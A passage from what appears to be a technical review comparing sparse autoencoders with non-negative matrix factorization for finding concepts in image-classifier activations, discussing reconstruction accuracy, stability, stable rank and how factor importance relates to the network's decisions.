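A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small neural network to compute coefficients, most of which are zero. It usually has many more directions than there are channels, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls essential to the approach. So many factors would add little to ordinary NMF, because one factor per channel is enough to reproduce A exactly. An SAE limits how many directions each row of A can use, so extra directions can still improve the fit.

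SAEs are also easier to train on large collections. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, with 7 × 7 positions per image and 2,048 channels per position, give a matrix of about 130 billion numbers, or roughly 500 gigabytes. An SAE can process this matrix in small batches, while standard NMF programs work on all of it at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that NMF takes a lot of computation when the dictionary is large.

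This makes it practical to learn one set of concepts for all classes. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues usually trained five times as many directions as channels, or 10,240 for a layer with 2,048 channels. An SAE can therefore use the same direction for the ears of different breeds, whereas ICE uses separate factors for each breed and does not match them.

The 2023 comparison included an SAE only in a picture of the top concepts for the class "rabbit". The 2025 paper compared several SAEs numerically with semi-NMF and convex NMF, the variants that accept negative activations. Its main table covers DINOv2, a vision transformer, and uses 2,000 concepts, about 90% of which are inactive at any position.

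| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Stable rank of the directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on the coefficients | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE, which keeps only the largest coefficients | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE, which learns a threshold | 89.9% | 0.539 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 |

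Stability here is the average cosine between matched directions, so higher is better. The ordinary SAEs are much more accurate but much less stable than the two NMF variants.

#### Is the gap in accuracy due to NMF?

Semi-NMF's constraints cannot explain why it reconstructs less accurately than an SAE. Both methods allow any directions and require non-negative coefficients, but an SAE is also limited to coefficients that its small network can compute. With the same number of concepts and the same limit on how many are active, the best semi-NMF solution is therefore at least as accurate as the best SAE, apart from any constant the SAE adds.

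The difference must come from how the researchers fitted the models. They trained both NMF variants by gradient descent and made them sparse with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. This penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, which worsens the reconstruction. The SAE with a coefficient penalty was also less accurate than the other two, which is consistent with this explanation. A version of semi-NMF that kept only the largest coefficients would allow a fairer comparison.

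SAEs have a practical advantage over NMF. A trained SAE computes a new image's coefficients in a single pass, while NMF has to solve a small optimization problem for every position.

#### Is the gap in stability real?

The last column of the table is a reason for caution about the stability scores. The stable rank is 1 if all the directions are the same and equals the number of directions if they are all perpendicular and equally long. Semi-NMF has 2,000 directions but a stable rank of only 5.4, so a single shared direction accounts for almost a fifth of their total squared length, compared with less than 1% for the TopK SAE. In both NMF variants, the two most similar directions have a cosine of 0.999, so at least one pair is nearly identical.

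Fel and colleagues regard the low rank as a sign of structure, such as groups of related concepts. That is possible, but directions that are close together also make it easier to find a close match in another run. The 2,000 concepts of semi-NMF may include far fewer distinct ones. Removing near-duplicates before measuring stability would show how much of the score is due to them.

The archetypal SAE combines the two approaches. Like convex NMF, it builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. To limit the computation, Fel and colleagues first reduced the activations to 32,000 k-means centres and averaged those. The relaxed version in the table also allows small deviations from these averages. It was almost as accurate as the best SAE and about as stable as convex NMF, but the same caution applies because its stable rank is low.

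In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) show theoretically that different training runs of an SAE are likely to produce different concepts. They change the TopK design and its training to make the result closer to unique, and report lower reconstruction error and better stability than the standard version. The trade-off between accuracy and stability in SAEs is therefore probably avoidable.

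### What is known for convolutional networks

There is less evidence on convolutional networks. Fel and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, better than semi-NMF and convex NMF did, as in the transformers they tested. They did not include ordinary NMF, even for ResNet-50, whose activations are non-negative after ReLU. They also standardized the activations before the comparison, which makes many values negative and so rules out ordinary NMF for any network.

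Another of their tests did include ResNet-50 and checked whether each method could separate known objects. The researchers made collages of four different objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and averaged the network's activations for each collage. They gave every method as many concepts as there were objects. For each object, they picked the concept and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present.

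| Method, on ResNet-50 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 75.8% |
| K-means | 76.2% |
| TopK SAE | 81.5% |
| PCA | 82.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 83.3% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 96.0% |

Semi-NMF scored slightly higher than the ordinary SAE in this test, and the relaxed archetypal SAE scored much higher than both. The other scores are less impressive than they look. Each collage contains only four objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 possible objects and 80% with 20.

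Rocchi and colleagues also studied ResNet-50. They tested whether a linear formula could predict the strengths of a concept bottleneck model's human-labelled concepts from an SAE's coefficients. On ImageNet, the coefficients of a trained TopK SAE explained 71% of the variation in these strengths, and those of an untrained SAE with random weights explained 32%. On the bird photographs, the figures were 96% and 85%. A high score on the birds is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found meaningful concepts, because random directions preserve most of the same information. The test did not include NMF, but scoring its factors this way would require the same comparison with a random baseline.

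None of these measurements shows whether people would understand an SAE's concepts better than NMF factors. In the DINOv2 comparison, 90% sparsity leaves about 200 active concepts at each position, too many for a person to read. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' matching task with the five most influential concepts from each method would test this directly, provided both methods used the same layer and images.

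### A concept with a name and a concept in use

PCA preserved the network's output best in Zhang and colleagues' fidelity tests, but people had the most trouble recognizing its components. Factors that are useful for reproducing predictions are therefore not necessarily easy to recognize, or vice versa.

In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues gave the example of grass in a photograph of a St Bernard. Grass may be important for describing the activations, and anyone could name it, but the network may not need it to recognize the dog. Suppose the network averages the layer's activations and passes them to a linear classifier. A grass factor with an average coefficient of 3 that raises the class's score by 0.1 per unit contributes 0.3 to the score. A factor for the dog's head with an average coefficient of 0.5 and an effect of 4 per unit contributes 2, although it is much weaker in the activations.

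In this linear case, Fel and colleagues proved that ranking the factors by such contributions gives the best possible results on deletion and insertion tests. Several popular ways of estimating importance give the same ranking. The proof applies only to the order of factors within a given factorization.

Their analysis of the class "lemon" shows how the names and importance of factors can be used together. They found the most influential factor in each image and checked how often the network classified such images correctly. A factor for the texture of lemon peel was the most influential in 90% of the images. A factor for piles of round, yellow objects is easy to name, but the network was right only 40% of the time when it relied most on this factor. The peel factor also suggested why the network had mistaken an orange for a lemon, and one could test this explanation by changing the orange's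 texture in the photograph.

The 2025 paper measures the link to the network's decisions more directly, by comparing concepts with the final layer's weights for each class. For ResNet-50, the average cosine between a class's weights and the closest concept was between 0.23 and 0.33 for TopK SAEs of different sizes, and about 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE at its best setting. But a direction that closely matches these weights represents the whole class rather than a part such as an ear. NMF would also be at a disadvantage on this measure, because its factors cannot match negative weights. For a class with the weights (1, 0.5, −1), a non-negative factor can reach a cosine of at most 0.75. The factor (2, 1, 0) reaches only this value, even though no other non-negative factor of the same length raises the class score more.

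A network can also use a feature that people have no word for. For example, a factor might respond to a certain fur texture only where it meets a collar, and strongly affect the score for a breed. Participants in a naming test might call it "fur", "neck" or "collar", and their disagreement would count against the factor even if it described the network's behaviour accurately.
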